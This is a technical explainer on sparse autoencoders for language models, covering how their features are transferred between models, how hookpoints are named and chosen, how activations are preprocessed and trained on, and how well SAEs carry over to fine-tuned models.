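# Transferring sparse autoencoder features between language models, and choosing the hookpoints

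## Why features are transferred between language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal numbers into parts, called features, that people can often name, such as "this text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". Transferring features means learning them on one model, the source model, and then using them on another, the target model. The main reason to do this is that training and labelling SAEs in bulk is expensive, and new language models keep arriving. The main difficulty is that each model represents information in its own coordinates.

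### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as follows. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. Each block computes its output from the vector and adds that output to the vector rather than replacing it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token.

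The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the output of every block so far, and layers pass information to each other only through it. An activation is the vector a model computes at one place for one token, for example the residual stream after layer 12 at the token "bridge". The length of the residual-stream vector is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Pythia-70M, a small research model used in the main experiments of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), has a width of 512.

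### Concepts as directions

One of those 512 numbers rarely means anything by itself. The working assumption in this field is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the familiar example from word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". If one feature has direction W₁ and strength x₁, and a second has direction W₂ and strength x₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus a similar term for every other feature present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It allows a feature to depend on the text in a very complicated way, as long as the feature appears in the activation as a direction.

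The hypothesis that features are directions probably doesn't hold for every feature. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) also think it unlikely that it does, although their transfer method in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* relies on the hypothesis. The method only requires that enough features are directions.

A 512-dimensional space also has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two, so they could not all be perpendicular. This causes interference, in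 which one active feature makes several others look faintly active. But rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. If real models do it, inspecting the coordinates of an activation one at a time will not reveal the features, and any method that finds at most 512 directions will miss some of them.

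An SAE is a way to find the larger set of features. Its encoder compares the activation with each feature's detecting direction and switches on the few features that respond. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activation by adding up those features' writing directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature responded. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately with few active features. Its full set of features is called its dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. According to Anthropic, the same feature also fires on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese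 and Greek.

### Measuring an SAE

Four numbers recur in almost every experiment on transfer.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error of an SAE's reconstructed activations, divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the SAE's error is one-fifth of that baseline, its FVU is 0.2 and its explained variance is 0.8.

The loss increase measures the damage to the model's predictions. The experimenter replaces an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and records how much the next-token loss rises, in nats. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the loss of Google's Gemma-2-2B rose by 0.089 nats, from 3.107 to 3.196. The model therefore assigned the correct next token about 8.5% less probability on a typical prediction.

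L0 is the average number of features active on a token. If three tokens have 40, 60 and 80 active features, L0 is 60. For the Claude dictionaries it was below 300.

A feature is dead if it never activates on a large sample of text. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens and found that about 2% of features were dead in their 1-million-feature dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one, and 65%, or roughly 22 million features, in the 34-million one.

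These measures can conflict. In *Gemma Scope*, a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found similar FVU for SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but a consistently higher loss increase for the residual stream. They conjecture that one block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error for later layers, while an error in the stream itself affects every later layer. Reconstruction is also easier with more active features, so a low FVU is impressive only in comparison with SAEs of similar L0. None of the four measures tests whether the features are labeled correctly.

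### The cost of starting again

An SAE is trained on activations from one place in one model. Training a single SAE does not take much compute. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports 2.1 hours on one A100 graphics processor for GPT-2 Large and 8.2 hours for Gemma-2-2B, so avoiding a single training run would not justify much effort.

The problem is that a thorough study needs many SAEs. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, has 26 layers, and Lieberum and colleagues covered three sites in each. That makes 78 sites, and varying the size or sparsity of the dictionary requires more than one SAE per site. Their main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. It took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Its successor for the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope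 2* (2025), needed about 110 petabytes of storage and has over a trillion trained parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) then provided layer-by-layer SAEs for several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Smaller projects also train many SAEs. *DLM-Scope* (2026) typically uses 36 per model, with six sparsity settings at each of six layers.

Someone then has to label the features, in practice by asking another language model to describe the text that activates each one. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that this costs $65 with GPT-4o-mini, or $1,088 with GPT-4o, for one GPT-2 dictionary of about 25,000 features. At the same rates, labeling 30 million features would cost around $78,000 or $1.3 million. These estimates use 2025 prices with no discount for cached input, so they are on the high side for these models.

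The labels also need checking. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests them on Serbian, which is written in two alphabets. Many features kept their meaning when the script or language changed, but their labels became less reliable. Miss rates on Serbian reached four times the within-language floor, and nothing in the labels indicated where they would fail. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) use the term "transparency tax" for the combined work of training, labelling and validation, which must be repeated for each new model and layer.

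### Why a direction does not carry over

A feature's direction in one model, such as the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, often can't be used directly to find the same feature in another model because their activations have different lengths. A direction in Pythia-70M is a list of 512 numbers, while an activation in the open model OLMo-2-7B has 4,096. If the direction could be reused, that would be the obvious way to avoid repeating the work of finding the feature in each model.

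Equal widths would not solve the problem, because the residual stream's coordinates are largely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one can rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Suppose a model had only two dimensions and represented some concept along (1, 0). After a quarter turn, the concept would lie along (0, 1). The two models would give the same answer to every prompt, but an SAE trained on the first would read the concept from (1, 0) in the second, where that direction represents something unrelated. There is no reason to expect two models trained from different random starting points to share the same rotation.

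In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream are not completely arbitrary, because some stand out from the rest. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. This is little help with transfer, since a coordinate that stands out in both models can represent something different in each.

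*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a tool that takes a feature's decoder direction and writes an explanation of the feature. The tool worked on a second SAE from the same model and layer with no further training. A tool built for the 27-billion-parameter model needed one trained adapter to handle features from the 1-billion-parameter model and another for the 4-billion-parameter model.

There are four main routes from a source model to a target model:

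1. Reuse the SAE unchanged, which has a chance of working when the target is a fine-tuned version of the source and has kept nearly the same coordinates.
2. Learn a map between the two models' activations from text that both have processed, and carry the SAE or its directions through it; Chen and colleagues use an affine map, a matrix plus a bias, known as a stitch.
3. Train an SAE on each model separately, then match the features that respond to the same text.
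4. Train one shared dictionary on several models together, giving each model its own encoder and decoder, as Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, do.

Some projects combine reuse with retraining. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by taking the base models' SAEs and training them further on chat data.

### Three aims that need different evidence

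People transfer features for different reasons, and a result that is good news for one purpose can be useless for another.

Transferring an SAE saves compute if fitting the map and then training the transferred SAE to a given quality takes less compute than training a new one, even if the transferred SAE is inaccurate at first. When Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B, its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 0.21 to 0.42, which would make it a poor replacement for an SAE trained on the larger model. But on a pair of Pythia models, they trained the transferred SAE further, and it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than training from scratch. For small dictionaries there was no saving, because fitting the map took more compute than it saved. Matching two finished SAEs cannot save training compute, since both have already been trained.

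Reusing labels and tools requires each feature to mean the same thing in the target model as it did in the source. Low reconstruction error is weak evidence of this, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when individual features have changed meaning. The shared dictionary of Ognev and colleagues explained 0.803 of the variance on average across four models, against 0.831 for SAEs dedicated to each, so sharing reduced accuracy only slightly. They tested the labels separately by scoring each description against each model's own activations. The shared labels did about as well as labels for dedicated SAEs, although this comparison covered only descriptions that had already passed a threshold for clarity.

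The third, scientific aim is to learn whether models represent things alike, but the method can itself create the agreement it is used to measure. Ognev and colleagues note that when active features are selected jointly across several models, they fire together by construction, so they also measured the results of selecting features separately for each model. Flexible maps carry a similar risk. In experiments on different layers of a single model, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* reports that an unrestricted map from one layer's features to the next layer's compensated for the differences between them and left the features themselves unaligned. Success with a simple map is therefore better evidence of similarity than success with a complicated one.

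Results also depend on which models are chosen. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a common activation space for several model families, but first screened the candidates. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and measured how often a mapped activation could be matched to the right text among 4,096 options. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and the ones they rejected scored 5% or less. Screening is sensible for building a tool, but success with the models that passed cannot settle how widely separately trained models share features, which researchers still dispute.

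## How a sparse autoencoder is trained at a hookpoint

An SAE learns from the activation vectors at one hookpoint in one model. A hookpoint is a layer and a site within that layer. To use the SAE anywhere else, one needs to know the layer, the site, and how its developers preprocessed the vectors before training. Papers and software libraries differ on all three, sometimes while using the same terms.

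### The sites in one layer

Each transformer layer makes two additions to the residual stream. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, write both out with the normalization step that many diagrams omit. With names in place of their symbols, the equations are:

mid = pre + attention(norm(pre))

post = mid + MLP(norm(mid))

"Pre" is the residual stream entering the layer, "mid" is the stream between the attention block and the MLP block, and "post" is the stream leaving the layer. The norm step rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size before it enters a block, leaving the stream itself unchanged.

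In a residual stream with only two coordinates, if pre is (2, 1) and the attention block outputs (0.5, 0), then mid is (2.5, 1). If the MLP block then outputs (−0.5, 2), post is (2, 3). An SAE on the residual stream after this layer trains on the running total, (2, 3), while an SAE on the MLP output trains only on what that block added, (−0.5, 2). So if layer 5 writes a feature indicating that a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, an SAE on the residual stream at layer 12 can find that feature, provided no block in between has erased it. An SAE on the MLP output at layer 12 can find it only if that MLP block writes it again.

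An attention block runs several heads in parallel, then uses a matrix to mix their results into a single vector of the model's width. "Attention output" can mean the heads' results before that matrix or the vector after it. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope's attention SAEs on the heads' results, joined end to end. In Gemma 2 2B this gives a vector of 2,048 numbers, compared with 2,304 in the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector after the matrix for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. A decoder direction from these Qwen3 attention SAEs can be added directly to the residual stream, while one from Gemma Scope's must pass through the mixing matrix first.

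### How software names a hookpoint

Work with SAEs often uses three libraries. TransformerLens reads and edits activations, SAELens loads and trains SAEs, and sparsify, from the research group EleutherAI, trains them. The table gives the hookpoint names for layer 5 of a Llama-style model.

| Site | Contents | TransformerLens (older names) | sparsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the layer | Running total up to layer 4 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `layers.4` |
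| Residual stream between the blocks | The same, plus layer 5's attention output | `blocks.5.hook_resid_mid` | none |
| Residual stream after the layer | Running total up to layer 5 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `layers.5` |
| Attention output | What layer 5's attention block adds | `blocks.5.hook_attn_out` | `layers.5.self_attn` |
| MLP output | What layer 5's MLP block adds | `blocks.5.hook_mlp_out` | `layers.5.mlp` |

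The hookpoint names in sparsify are the model's PyTorch module names, so they depend on the architecture. For example, the same layer in GPT-2 is called `h.5`.

TransformerLens has recently moved in the same direction. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, hook names in the current default system follow each architecture, and a compatibility mode makes the older names work again. The stream entering layer 5 is now `blocks.5.hook_in`, and the stream leaving it is `blocks.5.hook_out`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` as the residual stream after attention, although the name suggests the attention block's output alone. One line of code can check which vector the hook returns. If subtracting `blocks.5.hook_in` from that vector gives what the attention block added, the vector is the residual stream.

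SAELens identifies an SAE by a release and an id. In some releases the id is a hookpoint name, such as `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, but Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one set of SAEs, warns that this won't always be the case, so it is safer to read the hookpoint from the SAE's configuration.

The most common mistake is an off-by-one error in the layer number. The input to layer 3 is the output of layer 2, so `blocks.3.hook_resid_pre` and `blocks.2.hook_resid_post` name the same vector. Papers differ on which number to use. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, the vector with index 3 is the input to layer 3, but in the notation of Dimakopoulos and colleagues it is the output of layer 3. Lieberum and colleagues number layers from 0, but the numbers in *Qwen-Scope*'s release table start at 1. In Hugging Face's transformers library, entry 0 of the list of hidden states holds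 the token embeddings, so entry 3 is the output of layer 2, counting layers from 0.

An off-by-one error in the layer index doesn't cause a crash, because the vector still has the right length. Neighboring layers are similar enough that the SAE may still produce plausible features, with somewhat worse reconstruction. The error can also spoil other calculations. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) studies how an attention block responds to a feature by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by that block's weights. For an SAE on the output of layer 12, this calculation needs layer 13's weights, because layer 12's attention block has already run.

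### From text to training vectors

Researchers first run the language model on text and save its activations at the hookpoint. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout training. The amount of text varies widely. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope's smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and its largest on 16 billion, while the main experiment in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* used 200,000. At 8 billion tokens, the activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. Activations from the same document resemble each other, so researchers usually shuffle them. Lieberum and colleagues did this in buckets of about a million.

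The next step is to discard some activations. Lieberum and colleagues dropped the activations from padding and from the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. For the SAEs they trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they also dropped those from the fixed tokens that open the user's turn, because these tokens are identical in every document and have much larger activations.

This matters more than it sounds. In many models, a few tokens, often including the first in the text, have enormous values in a few coordinates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that these can put between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance at a middle layer along a single direction. An SAE then gets an excellent score for rebuilding that one direction. If w is the direction's share of the variance, the total fraction of variance unexplained is

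FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU of everything else).

Suppose the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99) and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. A total FVU of 0.003 then means an FVU of 0.3 in the other directions, where most of the interesting features are. This was roughly the case for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

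Dropping the first token fixes the problem in only some models. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. *Qwen-Scope* instead removed activations with an extremely large norm (length), but it gives no cutoff. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm, and each removed only about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers tested. The error outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the reported FVU before this filtering, and nearly equal to it afterward. Another remedy is to subtract the dominant direction, train the SAE on what is left, and add the direction back to the output. This reduced the remaining error by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% on the other models tested.

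The surviving activations then need a common scale, because their norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Lieberum and colleagues divided every activation at a hookpoint by one fixed number s, chosen so that the average squared norm is 1. This lets the same training settings work at every hookpoint. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a suite of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, also uses a fixed number, but chooses it so that the average norm equals the square root of the model's width. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 instead center and rescale each token's activation separately. Users can fold a fixed number into the SAE's weights after training, but they have to repeat the per-token calculation every time they run the SAE.

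### Encoding, decoding and updating

Call the normalized activation x. An SAE has two matrices, an encoder E and a decoder D, and two bias vectors, which are constants learned in training: b, with the same length as x, and c, with one entry per feature. A forward pass is

z = E(x − b) + c

f = σ(z)

x̂ = Df + b.

The vector z contains a raw score for every feature. The sparsity rule σ sets most of these scores to zero, leaving f, which contains the strengths of the active features, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of E is a feature's encoder direction, and each column of D is its decoder direction. For Qwen3-1.7B, *Qwen-Scope* uses activations of 2,048 numbers and dictionaries of about 32,000 features, so E and D together have roughly 134 million entries.

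For each batch, the training program computes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², adds a penalty if the sparsity rule needs one, and adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce the total slightly. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations, so 4 billion tokens gave about a million updates. They started E as the transpose of D, so each feature initially detected the same direction it wrote, but then let training change the two matrices independently. They also reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each update. Otherwise, in an SAE with a penalty on feature strengths, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling every decoder direction.

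After training, Lieberum and colleagues folded the scale s into the SAE's parameters so that it accepts raw activations. The matrices stay the same, the decoder bias becomes sb, the encoder bias becomes s(c − Eb), and any activation thresholds are multiplied by s. Scaling the input again when using such an SAE will give the wrong features.

Squared error weights all parts of an activation equally, whether or not the model uses them. McDougall and colleagues therefore ended the training of a few Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a short extra phase, in which they ran the rest of the model on the reconstruction and added a penalty for the difference between the resulting predictions and the model's original ones.

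### Three sparsity rules

The oldest rule is ReLU with an L1 penalty. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and the loss includes the sum of the feature strengths:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

A larger λ gives fewer active features, but the penalty also shrinks the features that should be active. Suppose a single feature is present with strength 3 and its decoder direction has length 1. If the SAE gives this feature an activation of f, the loss is (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the activation is 2.8 instead of 3.

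TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, so L0 is k by design and no sparsity penalty is needed. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ, leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so the number of scores it keeps can vary by token. With k = 2 and every threshold at 0.5, if a token's scores are 3.0, 2.5, 1.2 and 0.4, TopK keeps the first two and JumpReLU keeps the first three. If the scores are 3.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, TopK still keeps two, while JumpReLU keeps one.

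JumpReLU's loss penalizes the number of active features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features).

This is hard to train because a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes the count, so the usual gradient is zero. The workaround treats the step at the threshold as a steep ramp of width ε, so that scores very close to the threshold produce a gradient. Lieberum and colleagues found that too wide a ramp gave worse reconstructions and too narrow a one left the thresholds untrained. They chose ε = 0.001, which makes sense only for activations scaled to an average squared norm of 1. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalized the squared distance between the count and a chosen target instead of the count itself. They also penalized features that fire too often, and an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated all features active on more than 10% of tokens.

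TopK and JumpReLU both outperform ReLU with L1 on the usual measures. He, Shu and colleagues compared TopK to ReLU with L1 on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that TopK cut L0 from around 150 to 50 with equal or better reconstruction. They found no significant difference in how interpretable the features were. After training, they converted their TopK SAEs to JumpReLU, with a threshold that keeps k features active on average.

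The older rule, ReLU with an L1 penalty, is better at recovering the same features when training starts from a different random seed, which matters for transfer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks features by how much the model's loss rises when each is removed, takes the top 50, and looks for a close match in a second SAE trained on the same data. On GPT-2, 100% of the top 50 had a match under ReLU with L1, against 11.5% under JumpReLU and 5.5% under TopK. The suggested reason is that TopK does not penalize large feature strengths, so many different combinations of features can rebuild the one dominant direction equally well. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the figure from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction by less than 1%, so it looks worthwhile for anyone who intends to compare dictionaries later. The effect is concentrated in models with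 a very dominant direction, and on Gemma-2-2B plain TopK already reached 80.5%.

### Dead features

A feature outside the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. A feature that never reaches the top k therefore never improves and stays dead for the rest of training.

A common remedy, which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, is an auxiliary loss. The SAE first makes its normal reconstruction, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. Then the highest-scoring dead features, and only those, make their own attempt ê at rebuilding e. The total loss is

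‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖².

The dead features now get a gradient toward whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. The Qwen team used this method with α = 1/32 and report a negligible number of dead features in almost all of their SAEs. He, Shu and colleagues instead began training with as many active features as the model's width, 4,096, and reduced the number to k over the first 10% of training, which gave more features a chance to learn early. They regard about 10% inactive features as satisfactory, but counted over a sample of only 100,000 tokens. Some of those features would probably have fired on the 10 million tokens that Anthropic used for its Claude dictionaries, so the two groups' percentages aren't comparable.

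### What the public suites cover

Few people who transfer an SAE have trained the original themselves. They usually start from a public suite, so they can choose only from the hookpoints it covers.

| Suite | Models | Layers and sites | Sparsity rule | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (August 2024) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Every layer of 2B and 9B: attention, MLP, residual. Three layers of 27B: residual only | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million |
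| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 layers: attention, MLP, residual | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | Every layer: attention, MLP, residual | JumpReLU | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer: residual only | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (June 2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Every layer of 1.7B and 4B: attention, MLP, residual. Layers 0–8 of 8B: residual only | JumpReLU | 16,000 or 65,000 (for 1.7B) |

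All five suites have SAEs for the residual stream after a layer, and none has SAEs for the stream between the attention and MLP blocks. The largest dictionaries exist only for the residual stream at a few layers. Gemma Scope 2 has million-feature dictionaries at four depths, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. It has SAEs for both the base and chat versions of every model, while Qwen-Scope covers the base version of six models and the chat version of the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B. The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs are all for chat models, and He, Wang and colleagues planned to release the weights some months after the paper.

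Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 also include transcoders, which resemble SAEs but take an MLP block's input and predict its output. A transcoder's encoder and decoder directions belong to different sites, so a transfer would have to account for both.

### Whether some sites give better SAEs

Published comparisons disagree about which hookpoint gives the best SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues found a higher loss increase for residual-stream SAEs, and McDougall and colleagues found the same on Gemma 3. He, Shu and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs generally did better than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, on both loss and reconstruction. They conjecture that some features are spread over the outputs of several blocks, so an SAE trained on one block's output captures only part of such a feature. He, Wang and colleagues found that SAEs on attention outputs recovered Qwen3-1.7B's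 performance less well than SAEs on the residual stream or MLP outputs.

Some of this probably comes from the measurements. He, Shu and colleagues define explained variance by dividing the error by the activation's squared length, whereas the usual definition divides it by the activation's squared distance from the average activation. An SAE that always output the average would score zero on the usual definition and above zero on theirs. If the residual stream has a large average vector, their definition inflates the scores of residual-stream SAEs, but it can't explain their result on loss.

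Comparing sites by loss is also difficult, because the model depends on some sites much more than others. In an invented example, a model's normal loss is 3.0. Replacing one attention output with zeros might raise it to 3.1, and replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction might raise it to 3.05. For the whole residual stream, zeros might raise the loss to 12 and a reconstruction might raise it to 3.2. The residual-stream SAE raises the loss four times as much as the attention SAE (0.2 against 0.05), but it recovers 98% of the performance lost to zeroing, while the attention SAE recovers half. The ranking can therefore flip depending on whether one reports the increase in loss or the fraction recovered. He, Wang and colleagues describe their measure as the extent to which the original performance is recovered. If they mean a fraction, that alone could account for much of their disagreement with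 Gemma Scope.

In the same experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream and MLP outputs did well in the first two layers, markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better from layer 5 onward. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that these early layers are a transitional stage in which features are more mixed. I don't expect the exact layer numbers to hold for other models, and no site looks like a safe default for quality. The residual stream still has a practical advantage for transfer because all the large SAE suites cover it.

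### What training fixes for a later transfer

A trained SAE reflects the choices made in training, and several of them can cause problems in a new model even if the SAE's features exist there.

Activation scale is the easiest thing to get wrong. A JumpReLU threshold is an absolute number, so if the threshold is 0.5 and the target's activations are twice as large as the source's, a feature that would have scored 0.3 and stayed off can score 0.6 and switch on. The resulting jump in L0 is a sign of the mismatch. A TopK SAE doesn't provide this warning, because it activates exactly k features even when its dictionary can't describe the activations at all. If the SAE rescales each token separately, that nonlinear step also interferes with a linear map between models.

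An SAE that never saw the first token during training can't be expected to handle it well, so evaluations on the target model should leave out the same tokens. Otherwise, the few enormous activations may dominate the result. Reconstruction can also get worse on texts longer than those used in training. He, Shu and colleagues trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens and then tested on documents of 8,192. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. That loss is small, but it occurred without any change of model, so a transfer test on longer texts would wrongly include it in the loss caused by transfer.

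The site has to be the same kind of activation in both models, not just have the same name, since "attention output" can refer to two different activations. The layer number means little outside the source model. For example, layer 12 is about halfway through the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B but about a quarter of the way through the 46-layer Gemma 2 27B.

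## Applying an autoencoder unchanged to a related model

The simplest way to transfer an SAE is to run it unchanged at the same hookpoint in the target model. This can work when developers made the target from the source model by fine-tuning or pruning. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new text, such as chats, and usually changes each weight only slightly. Pruning sets some weights to zero to reduce the compute needed to run the model. Neither changes the number of layers or, in the experiments below, the width, so the residual stream after layer 12 exists in both models and has the same length.

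The coordinates usually carry over too, because nothing in further training favors rotating the residual stream. Each activation still shifts from x to x + δ, which changes the raw score of a feature with encoder direction e by e · δ. With a threshold of 0.5 and a change of −0.2, a feature that scored 0.9 stays on and one that scored 0.6 switches off. If fine-tuning freezes every layer up to the hookpoint, δ is zero and the SAE's output is identical, although later layers may now use the features differently.

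### Base and chat models

In 2024, researchers trained separate SAEs on a middle layer of the residual stream in the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, then swapped them. On web text, the base SAE raised the Mistral chat model's loss by almost the same amount as the chat model's own SAE, though with more active features. Both SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately on chat-formatted text, but the base SAE was still nearly as accurate as the chat SAE.

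The swap failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, probably because its base and chat weights differ far more than those of other such pairs. It worked as usual on the next generation, Gemma 2. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a base SAE raised the loss of Gemma 2 2B by 0.863 nats on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. Switching models added only 0.023 nats, but the SAE already raised the loss a lot on the base model. *DLM-Scope* reports that SAE features also stay stable through the instruction tuning of diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

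The Mistral and Qwen results leave out activations with very large norms. These made up about 0.2% of activations in each chat model, and nearly all came from the start-of-text token, newlines or the first few positions. Each SAE reconstructed the other model's outliers very poorly, and the errors spread when the experimenters put the reconstructions back into the model. The likely reason is that a small percentage change to a very large activation is still a large change. If an activation is 20 times the usual length and fine-tuning changes it by 5%, the change is as long as an ordinary activation.

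Fine-tuning the SAE itself fixed this. The researchers trained the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with 800 million tokens for a chat SAE trained from scratch. The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed activations as well as the one trained from scratch, with fewer active features, and the outliers no longer had to be left out. The researchers did not test whether its features were as easy to interpret.

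Whether an unchanged SAE is good enough also depends on the text. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Gemma Scope's base SAEs with copies fine-tuned on chats, at five middle layers of a Gemma chat model. On the model's own responses, the base SAEs raised the loss by 0.125 to 0.179 nats, four to seven times as much as the fine-tuned ones (0.022 to 0.036). The paper treats this difference as unimportant for its purposes, and both sets recover at least 98% of the loss added by zeroing the activation, but that measure overstates how good residual-stream SAEs are. On web text, the fine-tuned SAEs' advantage was less consistent, and at layer 14 they were slightly worse.

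The same experiment tested how well the SAEs reconstructed the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that steers the model toward or away from refusing harmful requests. The fine-tuned SAEs reconstructed it with a cosine similarity of 0.98 and the base SAEs with 0.86 (errors of about 11 and 31 degrees). Safety researchers would care about this kind of direction, and chat training probably strengthened it. He, Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by training on the chat versions of Qwen3, because they considered these more representative of what people deploy.

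### Models fine-tuned for one task

A follow-up to the 2024 experiments tested SAEs trained on base models on a Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics and a first-generation Gemma 2B fine-tuned for Python. The Gemma model had also been through chat training, so two stages of training separated it from the model its SAE was trained on. The table compares each SAE's performance on the base and fine-tuned models.

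| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two models' activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Loss increase, base → fine-tuned | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Explained variance, base → fine-tuned | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activations | 0.96 | 0.39 |

An explained variance of −10.27 means that the squared error was about 11 times that of always predicting the average activation. But about 10% of the sampled Gemma features had a correlation above 0.8, so they fired on much the same tokens in both models. Some features may therefore transfer even when the SAE as a whole does not, although the experimenters warned that this could be noise.

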